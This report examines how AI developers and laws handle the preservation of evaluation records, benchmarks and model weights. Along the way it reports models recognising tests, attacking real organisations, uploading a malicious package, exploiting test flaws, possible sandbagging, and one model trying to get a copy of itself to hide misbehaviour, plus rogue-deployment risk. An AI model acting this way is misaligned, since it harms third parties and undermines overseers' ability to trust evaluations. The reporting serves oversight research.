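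Changing the grader can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose the old grader marked 50 of the first model's 200 answers as harmful (25%), and the new grader marks 60 of the second model's 200 answers as harmful (30%). The second model looks worse. But if the new grader would have marked 70 of the first model's answers as harmful (35%), the second model is actually better, chance aside. The developer can check this at any time by running the new grader on the first model's stored answers. If it also wants to know why the two graders disagree, it should run this check while the old grader still works.

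Ordinary software causes similar problems. OpenAI found that some tasks in the original SWE-bench could fail just because of the operating system or Python version. To avoid this, Epoch AI lists the exact versions of eight code libraries that models may use on FrontierMath. It also stops code after 30 seconds on "typical commodity hardware for the year 2025". A container would preserve the libraries but not the processor's speed. If an ordinary computer in 2030 is twice as fast, the same 30 seconds will allow twice as much calculation.

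The web is harder to preserve than software. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which describes a set of expensive runs on the hardest problems, the models could search the web. If someone repeats those runs a year later, the web will have changed, and a new paper may make one of the problems easy. Storing the pages that the first model opened helps explain its score but doesn't allow a fair repeat, because another model will look for other pages.

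Finally, people forget how they set up the test, or never knew. Anthropic believed that the tests in which Claude models attacked real organisations had no internet access, so a written record made at the time would have contained the same mistake. Only the transcripts contained evidence of what the network had allowed. A good way to find gaps in the written instructions is to have someone who didn't build the test run ten of its tasks once a year.

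### What developers promise about old models

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model answers. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases to the public, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the possible welfare of the models, and it listed lost research on past models as one downside of retiring them.

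thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called these steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs". OpenAI's retirement policy covers notice periods and replacement models but contains no promise to keep weights.

Anthropic's promise covers released models and heavily used internal ones but not the snapshots it tests during development, which leaves a gap for anyone checking a release decision. The invented developer tested snapshot 0312 and sold snapshot 0319, so the same promise would preserve 0319 but let the company delete 0312, the model that scored 34%. The gap affects Anthropic too, because it took several of its published biology scores from an earlier snapshot, and one of the four attacks involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that nobody could buy.

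Outsiders also have no way to check that Anthropic still has the weights. Cryptographers have a method for this, called *proof of retrievability*. The company publishes a fingerprint of the file when it archives it, and later answers questions about randomly chosen pieces, which it can do only if it still holds them. If 1% of the pieces were missing, 460 random checks would reveal the loss 99% of the time. Publishing a hash alone would not be enough, because a company could keep the hash and delete the file.

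Even with such a proof, outsiders could not use the model. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 GB and fits on one ordinary hard disk, but running it requires loading all 800 GB into the memory of at least ten graphics processors with 80 GB each. Anthropic can easily store old models' weights, but it still retires the models because, it explains, the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A re-run may also need the filters, hidden instructions and serving software that went with the model, and the promise doesn't mention those.

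Anthropic has since gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and to programmers who request access. It intends to approve these requests liberally, but has not committed to doing the same for other models. A developer could instead load a retired model for one week a year and let evaluators book time on it, which would be cheaper and might be enough for most re-runs.

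Models with published weights avoid the problem, as an essay on vale.rocks points out, because anyone with suitable hardware can keep running them. In *Proposal*, a post on Google's developer forum, a programmer asked the company to publish the weights of Gemini 2.5 for research and preservation when it retired the model. Publishing the weights would be a good way to preserve a model with no dangerous abilities, but it would be a mistake for a model that can help with weapons, because people who have the weights can train away the refusals and leave out the filters.

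### Tests that run but are no longer informative

SWE-bench Verified remained usable for about 18 months. OpenAI published this set of 500 programming problems in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

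One reason was faulty tasks. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the grader required a function called `get_annotation`, but that name did not appear in the task description, so correct solutions that used another name failed.

That makes 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the set. If none of the 82 could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Progress slowing at 80% was probably due to a shortage of solvable problems, but an observer might have mistaken it for a limit on the models' ability.

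The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could recite the original fix or exact details of the task for at least some problems. The Google model needed only a task's identification number to do this. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have revealed some of them, OpenAI used another model to check its questions for leaks. The exercise shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores.

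The two faults made each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the grader required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. A faulty task can therefore reward a model for what it has memorised, while a programmer working only from the task description would fail. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later found many broken tasks in that test too.

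Withholding questions or answers is the usual remedy for contamination, but the results can be hard to interpret, as FrontierMath shows. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares problems whose solutions OpenAI had with problems whose solutions Epoch had withheld. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second, which is consistent with mild contamination. On Tier 4, the research-level problems, it solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the second. Epoch considered neither difference statistically significant.

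Tier 4 stopped being useful for testing the best models after about 14 months. When it launched in July 2025, the top score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the test as saturated, meaning that scores are close enough to the maximum to leave little room for improvement.

The earlier scores came from 48 problems. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of them and removed seven, leaving 41, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers. A better model could solve only one more problem, and that gain would be indistinguishable from luck. If the 19 faulty problems had stayed in, a model that lost credit on all of them but answered the rest correctly would have scored about 60%, and the test would have seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement.

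In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and Epoch released a corrected version a month later. The corrections raised scores but left the order of the models broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Faulty tasks therefore matter less for ranking models than for checking whether a model is under a fixed limit. If a developer's limit is 40%, for example, faults that lower a model's score from 42% to 34% would make it wrongly appear to be under the limit.

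A score near the maximum may also reflect familiarity with old test material more than ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the consultancy noze, reports that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. The model may have known the old flaws from its training, or the new tasks may simply be harder. In either case, the 100% would be a poor guide to the model's performance on unpublished flaws.

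### Models that recognise a test

Another problem with tests of behaviour is that the model may notice it is being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) drew on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models before release. In 96% of runs of one of those tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The model may have considered the question without concluding that it was being evaluated, or without changing its behaviour. cheema calls a model "evaluation invariant" if it behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being evaluated, and for such a model even a rate of 100% would be harmless.

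*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American models. Old tests are probably the easiest to recognise, because models may have read about them in training.

A model that suspects a test can behave worse than it otherwise would, although people usually worry that it will behave better. Anthropic simulated the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and ran newer models through the simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have held back on a real network, so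 the 30% figure could overstate the danger.

The UK institute ran Mythos 5 in replicas of a test in which the model had tried to attack real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because harmful behaviour is still a warning when the model has recognised the test, although good behaviour is then only weak reassurance.

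### Whether old tests are worth keeping

A contaminated, saturated test full of errors is mostly useless for ranking the newest models or for arguing that one of them lacks a dangerous ability, and it is not worth spending much money to run it for those purposes. It still has other uses, which are a reason to keep it.

People may want to use a kept test to check an old claim about an old model. Contamination in later models doesn't affect that check, and a faulty answer key makes it more valuable. Epoch keeps the original FrontierMath Tier 4 online next to the corrected version, so readers can still see which test an old score refers to. When Epoch corrects a question, though, it can get new answers only from models that are still available.

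Old records are also useful after an accident. Anthropic used stored transcripts to find its four incidents and to build the simulation for newer models. It could not have built that simulation from a table of scores. Anthropic has since added a pre-release test in which the only solution lies outside the permitted systems, a situation it had not tested for before the incidents.

Safeguards are another case, because a good refusal test should be saturated. Suppose a model complies with one of 200 harmful requests, and the developer investigates whenever a new version complies with four or more. If the true rate stays at 0.5%, about 2% of runs will give a false alarm. If it rises to 5%, the test will catch the change 99% of the time. As long as the developer keeps adding new wordings, an old test of this kind can protect many later models, as SecureBio's did with the early GPT-6.2 Astra variant.

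Finally, a test that has become too easy for the best models may still be useful for weaker ones. A model at the level of GPT-5.4 Pro would still solve well under half of FrontierMath Tier 4, so the test could be used to track whether it improves or falls behind. Old hacking tests may likewise be useful for models with published weights, which nobody can recall after release. If the leading models passed a hacking test last year, governments will want to know when a freely downloadable model passes it. Contamination could make that seem to happen too early, so it would be wise to confirm a high score with some new tasks.

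### What to keep, and for how long

The cost of storage is rarely a good reason to delete anything. If each of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched were 10,000 words long, they would take up about 29 terabytes and fit on two large hard disks. Keeping models and environments working costs far more, so developers should keep nearly all the files but maintain only the tests that are still useful to someone.

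The periods below are a judgement, and the law may require longer ones. They allow for doubts that arise late. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, and the re-analysis of Study 329 appeared 17 years after the trial ended.

| Item | How long to keep it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record, settings, discarded prompts, and a pass or fail for each task | Permanently | They take up almost no space, and no later test can recover the reasons for a decision |
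| Transcripts of tests used in a release decision | Until ten years after the model's retirement | Investigators may look for something that nobody thought of at the time |
| Transcripts of routine tests | Three years, or until any investigation ends | Most will never matter, and some contain personal data |
| Weights of the tested snapshot, with its filters and serving software | As long as the transcripts of the release tests | Investigators may need to restart a run from the middle |
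| Outsiders' access to the model | Until retirement, then on request for at least three years | Serving it all the time is expensive, but an occasional week is not |
| Tasks, scoring rules, code and finished containers | As long as anyone cites a score from the test, with old versions next to corrected ones | A score means little without the version it came from |
| A working installation of the test | As long as it can detect a lost safeguard or tell some models apart | This needs staff time, including a trial run each year |
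| A model used as grader | Until its replacement has graded the same stored answers | Otherwise a change of grader can look like a change in the model |
| Weapons instructions in tasks or answers | One guarded copy, with a review every two years of whether anyone still needs it | Every copy could leak |

The weights, the access and the working installation are the expensive items for the invented developer. If it can afford only one, it should keep the weights of snapshot 0312. It can rebuild an installation from the containers and rent processors later, but it could never recreate lost weights exactly.

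All these periods depend on the developer surviving. Anthropic promised to keep the weights only for as long as the company exists, and did not name anyone to take them over. A developer that deposits its test files with an outside organisation could also deposit encrypted weights under the same agreement, with the key to be released only if the company closes.

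## What the law requires developers to keep

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to assess whether a very large model could cause mass casualties or comparable damage before releasing it. They would also have had to record the tests and results behind that assessment in a way that "provides sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and keep the record for as long as the model was available plus five years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

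New York's legislature put almost the same sentence into its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), on 19 December 2025. An amendment removed the sentence three months later. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on the most advanced models, but none requires developers to keep records that would let an outsider repeat a test.

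### What the clause would have preserved

For the invented developer's 200-task test, the clause would have covered the tasks, the harness, the settings and the score of 34%, because nobody could replicate the procedure without the first three and the score is a test result. It would not clearly have covered the reasons for the 40% limit or the 200 transcripts, which an outsider doesn't need to repeat the procedure. It also did not require the company to keep snapshot 0312. An outsider could have rebuilt the test or reused it on a later model, but could have re-run it on the snapshot only if the company still had it, and could not have re-scored the original run if the company had deleted the transcripts.

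Both versions contained a loophole as well, since the developer had to record this information only "as and when reasonably possible".

A duty to keep records doesn't necessarily include a duty to show them to anyone. New York's act let the attorney general ask to see the developer's safety protocol, its written plan for testing and safeguards, but gave nobody a right to see the test records. The clause mentioned "third parties" to set how detailed the records had to be. California's bill went further. It would have required an annual audit and given the auditor any unredacted material needed for it. A senior officer would also have had to sign a yearly statement to the attorney general, describing what they had reviewed before vouching for the company's compliance.

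Under the original RAISE Act, the five years began when deployment ended, and a developer's own use of a model counted as deployment. A company that stopped selling a model but kept using it for its own programming would have had to keep the records throughout that use and for five years afterward. For a model with published weights, it is hard to say when, or whether, deployment would have ended.

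### Why New York dropped it

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), replaces the entire original article with a new one that has no replication clause.

Hochul and legislators had agreed on the change before she signed the original. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her complaint that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she opened the negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53, the weaker law that California had passed after the veto of SB 1047. Legislators then restored some of the lost provisions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports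 that industry groups that had held fundraisers for Hochul pushed hard for the changes.

Hochul objected to the bill as a whole. This clause most likely disappeared because SB 53 had nothing like it and the legislators used their bargaining power on other provisions. City & State New York lists the major losses as a ban on releasing unsafe models and a rule that would have covered companies based on what they spent on computing instead of their revenue.

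Her complaint partly fits the clause, because "sufficient detail" could mean almost anything. But the legislature could have fixed that by requiring the record to include the snapshot, prompts, tools, limits, grader and result for each task. That would have been more specific than anything in the replacement law.

The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after signing. Hochul signed the amendment moving that date to 1 January 2027 on 27 March. On a literal reading, New York therefore had a replication duty for eight days, though probably no developer changed its files because of it.

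### What the state laws require instead

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and the amended RAISE Act require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. It may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the redacted information for five years.

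This leaves most of the evidence unprotected. Suppose the invented developer publishes a system card with the score of 34% and redacts one paragraph about a hacking technique. It must keep that paragraph for five years, but it can delete the 200 transcripts the next day. If it had left the technique out of the card, it would have had nothing to redact and would not have had to keep anything. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, advises them to prepare procedures for retaining unredacted documents but mentions no duty to retain the tests.

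The penalties are weak here too. Under the original RAISE Act, New York's attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation of any transparency requirement, including the duty to keep test records. The amended act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only when a company fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. These penalties don't explicitly cover failing to keep the unredacted text. A court might decide that a redacted document doesn't comply with the law if the original is gone, but the attorney general would have to argue for that interpretation.

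A company's own framework could fill the gap. If the invented developer promised in its framework to keep all transcripts for ten years, deleting them early would violate the framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. But the risk of a penalty also gives a cautious company a reason to leave such promises out of its framework.

New York could still require more. The amended act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". A rule making developers report the settings of each test would fit that wording well, but one making them store transcripts without reporting them would be harder to justify. DWT points out that California's law gives no agency such broad powers.

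New York is about to begin enforcing the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI unit on 17 November and that large developers must register with the state by 1 January.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same five-year rule for redacted text and adds two provisions that relate to testing records.

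Developers must provide their summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This will make it easier to compare many companies' reports, but it will do very little to help outsiders verify the claims, because a file that contains the entry "score: 0.34" is still only a summary. Since the developer has to make the file anyway, it could add the 200 passes and failures behind that score with almost no extra work, and outsiders could then compare a re-run with the original test, task by task.

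The other addition is an annual independent audit from 2028. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, which include following its own framework. If the invented developer's framework says it sets its limits before testing, the auditor would need evidence that the head of security chose the 40% limit on 1 March. The act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but doesn't require the developer to keep that evidence. It does require a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, so an auditor who found no records could at least report that.

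To protect secrets, the developer may limit how the auditor takes notes and copies, keeps or removes materials, and may require the auditor to work on its premises. Each restriction is reasonable for a weapons test, but if the developer applied them to everything, the auditor would have a signed report and no papers to support it. The developer must keep the report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years. No similar rule covers the supporting material, so if somebody challenged the audit in 2031, the auditor might have to defend it from memory.

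This is hard to reconcile with the act's requirement that audits follow generally accepted auditing standards, since under AS 1215 working papers are part of the audit. The act also exempts auditors' notes and working papers from freedom-of-information requests if the state obtains them, so the legislature evidently expected them to exist. A sensible contract would let the auditor write full notes and leave them in a sealed file, either on the developer's premises or with an outside organisation. This would protect the developer's secrets while ensuring that the evidence still existed in 2031.

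The state's access is limited too. The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days and show the report to the attorney general and the emergency management agency on request, but "with redactions". Under SB 1047, California's attorney general would have been entitled to an unredacted version.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused and has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

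A signatory sends the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report for each such model. Measure 7.3 of the code's safety and security chapter lists what the report must contain about testing:

- the results of every evaluation relevant to the model's systemic risks
- how the developer ran and scored each evaluation, what tasks it used, and how it drew out the model's abilities
- how the scores compare with human scores, where there are any, and with other versions of the model
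- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any particular runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk
- what access and resources the internal and external evaluators had
- the safeguards in place

This is a much fuller record than any American state requires. Five samples are too few to reveal most faults, but the AI Office can ask for a larger random sample later. Although this provision isn't written as a retention rule, it gives signatories a practical reason to keep all their transcripts, because they can't draw new samples from ones they have deleted.

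Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep documentation for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. The documentation includes detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, the evaluations and their results, and the safeguards. Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, so that they can show the AI Office that they followed the code. A detailed description of an evaluation might be enough to rebuild it, but whether it is enough for a re-run depends on how much detail the AI Office requires. Outsiders can't re-score a transcript from a description of it.

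The European rule requires records to be kept for ten years from the day a model goes on sale. The clause in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act required five years from the day the model was withdrawn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on sale for about 14 months, so the American clause would have required its records to be kept for a little over six years after release, compared with ten under the European rule. The American clause would have required longer retention only for a model that stayed on sale for more than five years.

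The AI Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer therefore has a much stronger incentive to keep good records in Europe than in New York, where the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million.

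### Proposals in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (*Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*) in the U.S. House of Representatives with four colleagues in July 2026. The bill's audit rules closely follow Illinois's, including the limits on auditors' note-taking. Developers would have to keep each audit report for as long as "a frontier model of such developer" is deployed, plus five years. Read literally, the five years would not start until the developer had withdrawn its last frontier model.

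The bill improves on the state laws in several ways. A developer that redacts a document would have to send the unredacted version to a new under secretary in the Department of Commerce, so a copy would exist outside the company. Failing to keep the redacted text would carry the same penalty as any other violation, up to $1 million for each day the failure continued.

The largest developers, those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also have to hire a licensed *independent verification organisation*. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, as well as whether it followed its own framework. It would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the government at least every six months. The developer could impose only narrowly tailored security rules, and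 the verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in the report. Illinois does not explicitly require auditors to disclose such limits, though they must describe what information they reviewed.

The standard for "adequate" is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The invented developer's record covers the risk of hacking fairly thoroughly but contains no estimate of benefits. A verifier would have to ask for one, and it is hard to see what test would produce it.

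The bill's rules on transparency and audits don't restore the replication clause, and the bill would make it hard for a state to restore it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reporting. It lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the relevant laws. New York's new office has not yet written a rule on test records, and the bill would probably prevent it from doing so.

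Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

Investigators with the power to demand documents can already obtain test records, regardless of AI laws. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI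 safety probe*.

The commission is using its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive practices. If a company advertises that its model resists misuse, the obvious way to check is to compare the advertisement with the company's own tests. A subpoena can obtain only records that still exist. It can stop a company from deleting relevant records from then on, but routine deletion may already have removed the transcripts of older models. The commission's files are also closed to outside researchers, so a subpoena does little to help them repeat a test.

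### The rules side by side

| Rule | What the developer must keep | For how long | Who may see it | Enough for a re-run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Tests and results, in enough detail to replicate the procedure | Availability plus five years | The annual auditor | Yes, if the tested snapshot survives |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed in 2025 (replaced) | The same | Deployment plus five years | No reader named | Yes, if the tested snapshot survives |
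| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Text redacted from published documents | Five years | No reader named | No |
| California SB 53 | Text redacted from published documents | Five years | No reader named | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Redacted text; audit reports | Five years; deployment plus five years | The auditor, under restrictions; the public and the state see redacted reports | No |
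| EU code of practice | Detailed descriptions of evaluations, results and safeguards | At least ten years from release | The AI Office | Perhaps, depending on the detail |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Redacted text; audit reports | At least five years from publication; deployment plus five years | Auditors, licensed verifiers and the Department of Commerce | No, though a verifier could ask for more |

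None of these rules requires a developer to keep the model it tested.

Other fields keep records for very different lengths of time. American auditors keep their files for seven years. US rules generally require doctors in drug trials to keep their records for two years after the drug is approved for the use they tested, or for two years after the research stops if the drug isn't approved. The EU requires a trial's main file to be kept for 25 years after the trial ends. The re-analysis of Study 329 appeared 17 years after that trial ended, so the EU rule would have protected the records it used, but the US minimum probably would not have.

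An AI model goes out of use much sooner than a drug, which is a fair argument for a shorter retention period, but the harm may not show up sooner. If a model helped somebody design a pathogen in its first year on sale, investigators might not trace the work back to the model for a decade.

### Records as proof of reasonable care

In a negligence suit, the court asks whether the company took the care a reasonable company would have taken in its position. The answer depends heavily on what the company knew at the time and which precautions it considered and rejected, and test records are often the best evidence of both.

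SB 1047 would have required AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and it listed four considerations for judging whether they had done so. One was the quality and rigour of the developer's "investigation, documentation, evaluation, and management of risks". The others were the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. None of the four was conclusive, so a developer with excellent records could still have lost in court.

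The current state laws don't let private individuals sue over violations. But New York's and Illinois's acts leave existing legal duties in place, so a hospital whose network was attacked with the invented developer's model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and both the hospital and the developer would want the record of the 200-task test.

The hospital's lawyers would point out that 31 of the failed runs had run out of tokens, that the margin of error included the 40% limit, and that a tester had asked for 200 more tasks and been refused. The company's lawyers would answer that the head of security had set the limit 12 days before the test and well below human professionals' score, had reviewed the results for three days, and had replied to the tester in writing. A jury could reasonably side with either. Without the record, the hospital might never learn about the tester, but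 the company would have only its employees' memories to show that it set the limit before the test.

Records also matter for the ban on misleading statements in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A false statement about catastrophic risk isn't a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that wrongly announced that no extra safeguards were needed would want records showing what information it had at the time.

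In US federal courts, deleting records early is risky for a company once it can foresee a lawsuit. If it deletes electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the company. Deleting records on an ordinary schedule, before anyone has complained, usually carries no such penalty. A legal retention period would therefore make the most difference to companies that delete routinely. It would also give careful companies a date after which they could discard old files without seeming to hide something.

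### The case for and against a stricter duty

Developers' main public argument has been about who should make the rules. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because it thought the federal government, not the states, should regulate the most advanced models. President Trump has taken up the same theme in an executive order that, according to DWT, directs agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT warns that New York's and California's laws could be prime targets.

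State rules on test records currently differ very little. The five-year rule for redacted text is nearly identical in California, New York and Illinois, and the FRONTIER Act copies it. A single good record of each test would satisfy all four, as well as most of what the EU code requires.

Another objection is that a file complete enough for a stranger to repeat a weapons test would be dangerous if stolen. That is a reason to guard the file closely, but the developer needs most of the material for its next model and will probably keep it anyway. The clause in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act did not require publication. The fear of lawsuits is a more serious obstacle, because a duty to keep records makes them available to opponents in court, however securely they are stored.

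New York's legislature made the supporters' case in the findings at the start of the amendment. It said that developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them were "providing information that is consistent and sufficient", so mandatory, standardised disclosures were necessary. However, the same bill repealed the only provision that would have set a standard for test records.

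The RAISE Act's sponsors nevertheless defended the compromise. State Senator Andrew Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country, and Assembly Member Alex Bores told City & State New York that it showed SB 53 was "merely a first step". In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, praised the "strong auditing provisions" of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, but asked for further improvements.

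Audits are more useful than a replication clause in that somebody actually looks at the files. They can also answer questions that re-running a test cannot, such as who approved a release. But an auditor who visits once a year can only examine records that the developer has kept. A short addition to any of these laws would require developers to keep the settings, the transcripts and the record of the decision for each test they cite as a reason for releasing a model. They would have to keep these until five years after the model is withdrawn and show them to the auditor on request.

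## What developers let outside evaluators see and repeat

Apart from regulators and, from 2028, auditors in Illinois, outsiders mostly see what a developer agrees to show them. Suppose the invented developer invites evaluators for two weeks before release. They could test the model on hacking tasks they write themselves. They could rerun the developer's 200 tasks to see whether they also get about 34%. Or they could skip testing and read the file, including the transcripts, the reasons for the 40% limit and the tester's objection.

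People call all of this "third-party evaluation", but only reading the file can show whether the decision followed from the evidence.

### New tests are common and repeats are rare

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were the developers' own. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some had funding from developers they helped to evaluate.

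When developers bring in outsiders, they mostly ask for new tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three kinds of outside work: evaluations using outsiders' own methods, reviews of OpenAI's methods, and sessions in which experts try the model on realistic tasks from their field. It does not list repeating OpenAI's tests. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' joint body, names confirming a developer's evaluations as a purpose of outside assessment, but only "where appropriate".

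Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with published weights, OpenAI trained it to be dangerous in biology and hacking to see how far an attacker could get. OpenAI explained that it asked outside organisations to review its methods and results, rather than repeat the experiment, because few of them have the equipment to repeat it. Over several weeks, it shared transcripts with the reviewers and collected their recommendations. It changed the experiment in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The review was probably a better use of the reviewers' time, since a faithful repeat would have copied the weaknesses that they persuaded OpenAI to fix.

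Such reviews seem to be becoming more common. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organisation's reviews of developers' risk assessments separately from its own model evaluations. METR (2025) describes reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and contributing to the gpt-oss assessment.

Some outside evaluators combine the developer's material with their own. To test GPT-5.5's safeguards, the UK's AI Security Institute used harmful requests from OpenAI but built its own attack around them. The attack got harmful answers across those requests. The institute would have learned much less by sending the same requests without the attack.

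### What deeper access has revealed

Evaluators who see only a model's answers can miss a lot. According to Future of Life Institute (2026), METR warned that it had limited information about o3 and that its preliminary evaluation was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance.

OpenAI has since given METR and Apollo Research the models' written reasoning where they need it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo used it. Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but this is less reassuring because its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison runs.

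The playbook also describes METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given level of reliability. The estimate was about 13 hours from the raw results, but fell to about six after people reviewed the successes and disqualified those in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test.

Other conclusions depend on information that only the developer has. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about how it had trained the model and what abilities it expected the model to have. Later, for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) credited OpenAI with sharing incidents from inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR added that it might worry more if future models caused far fewer incidents, because training could have taught them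 to avoid detection. No test just before release can rule that out, so an outsider would need to see the training runs and the monitoring logs.

When companies give outside evaluators access, the evaluators can reach findings that no benchmark would produce. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

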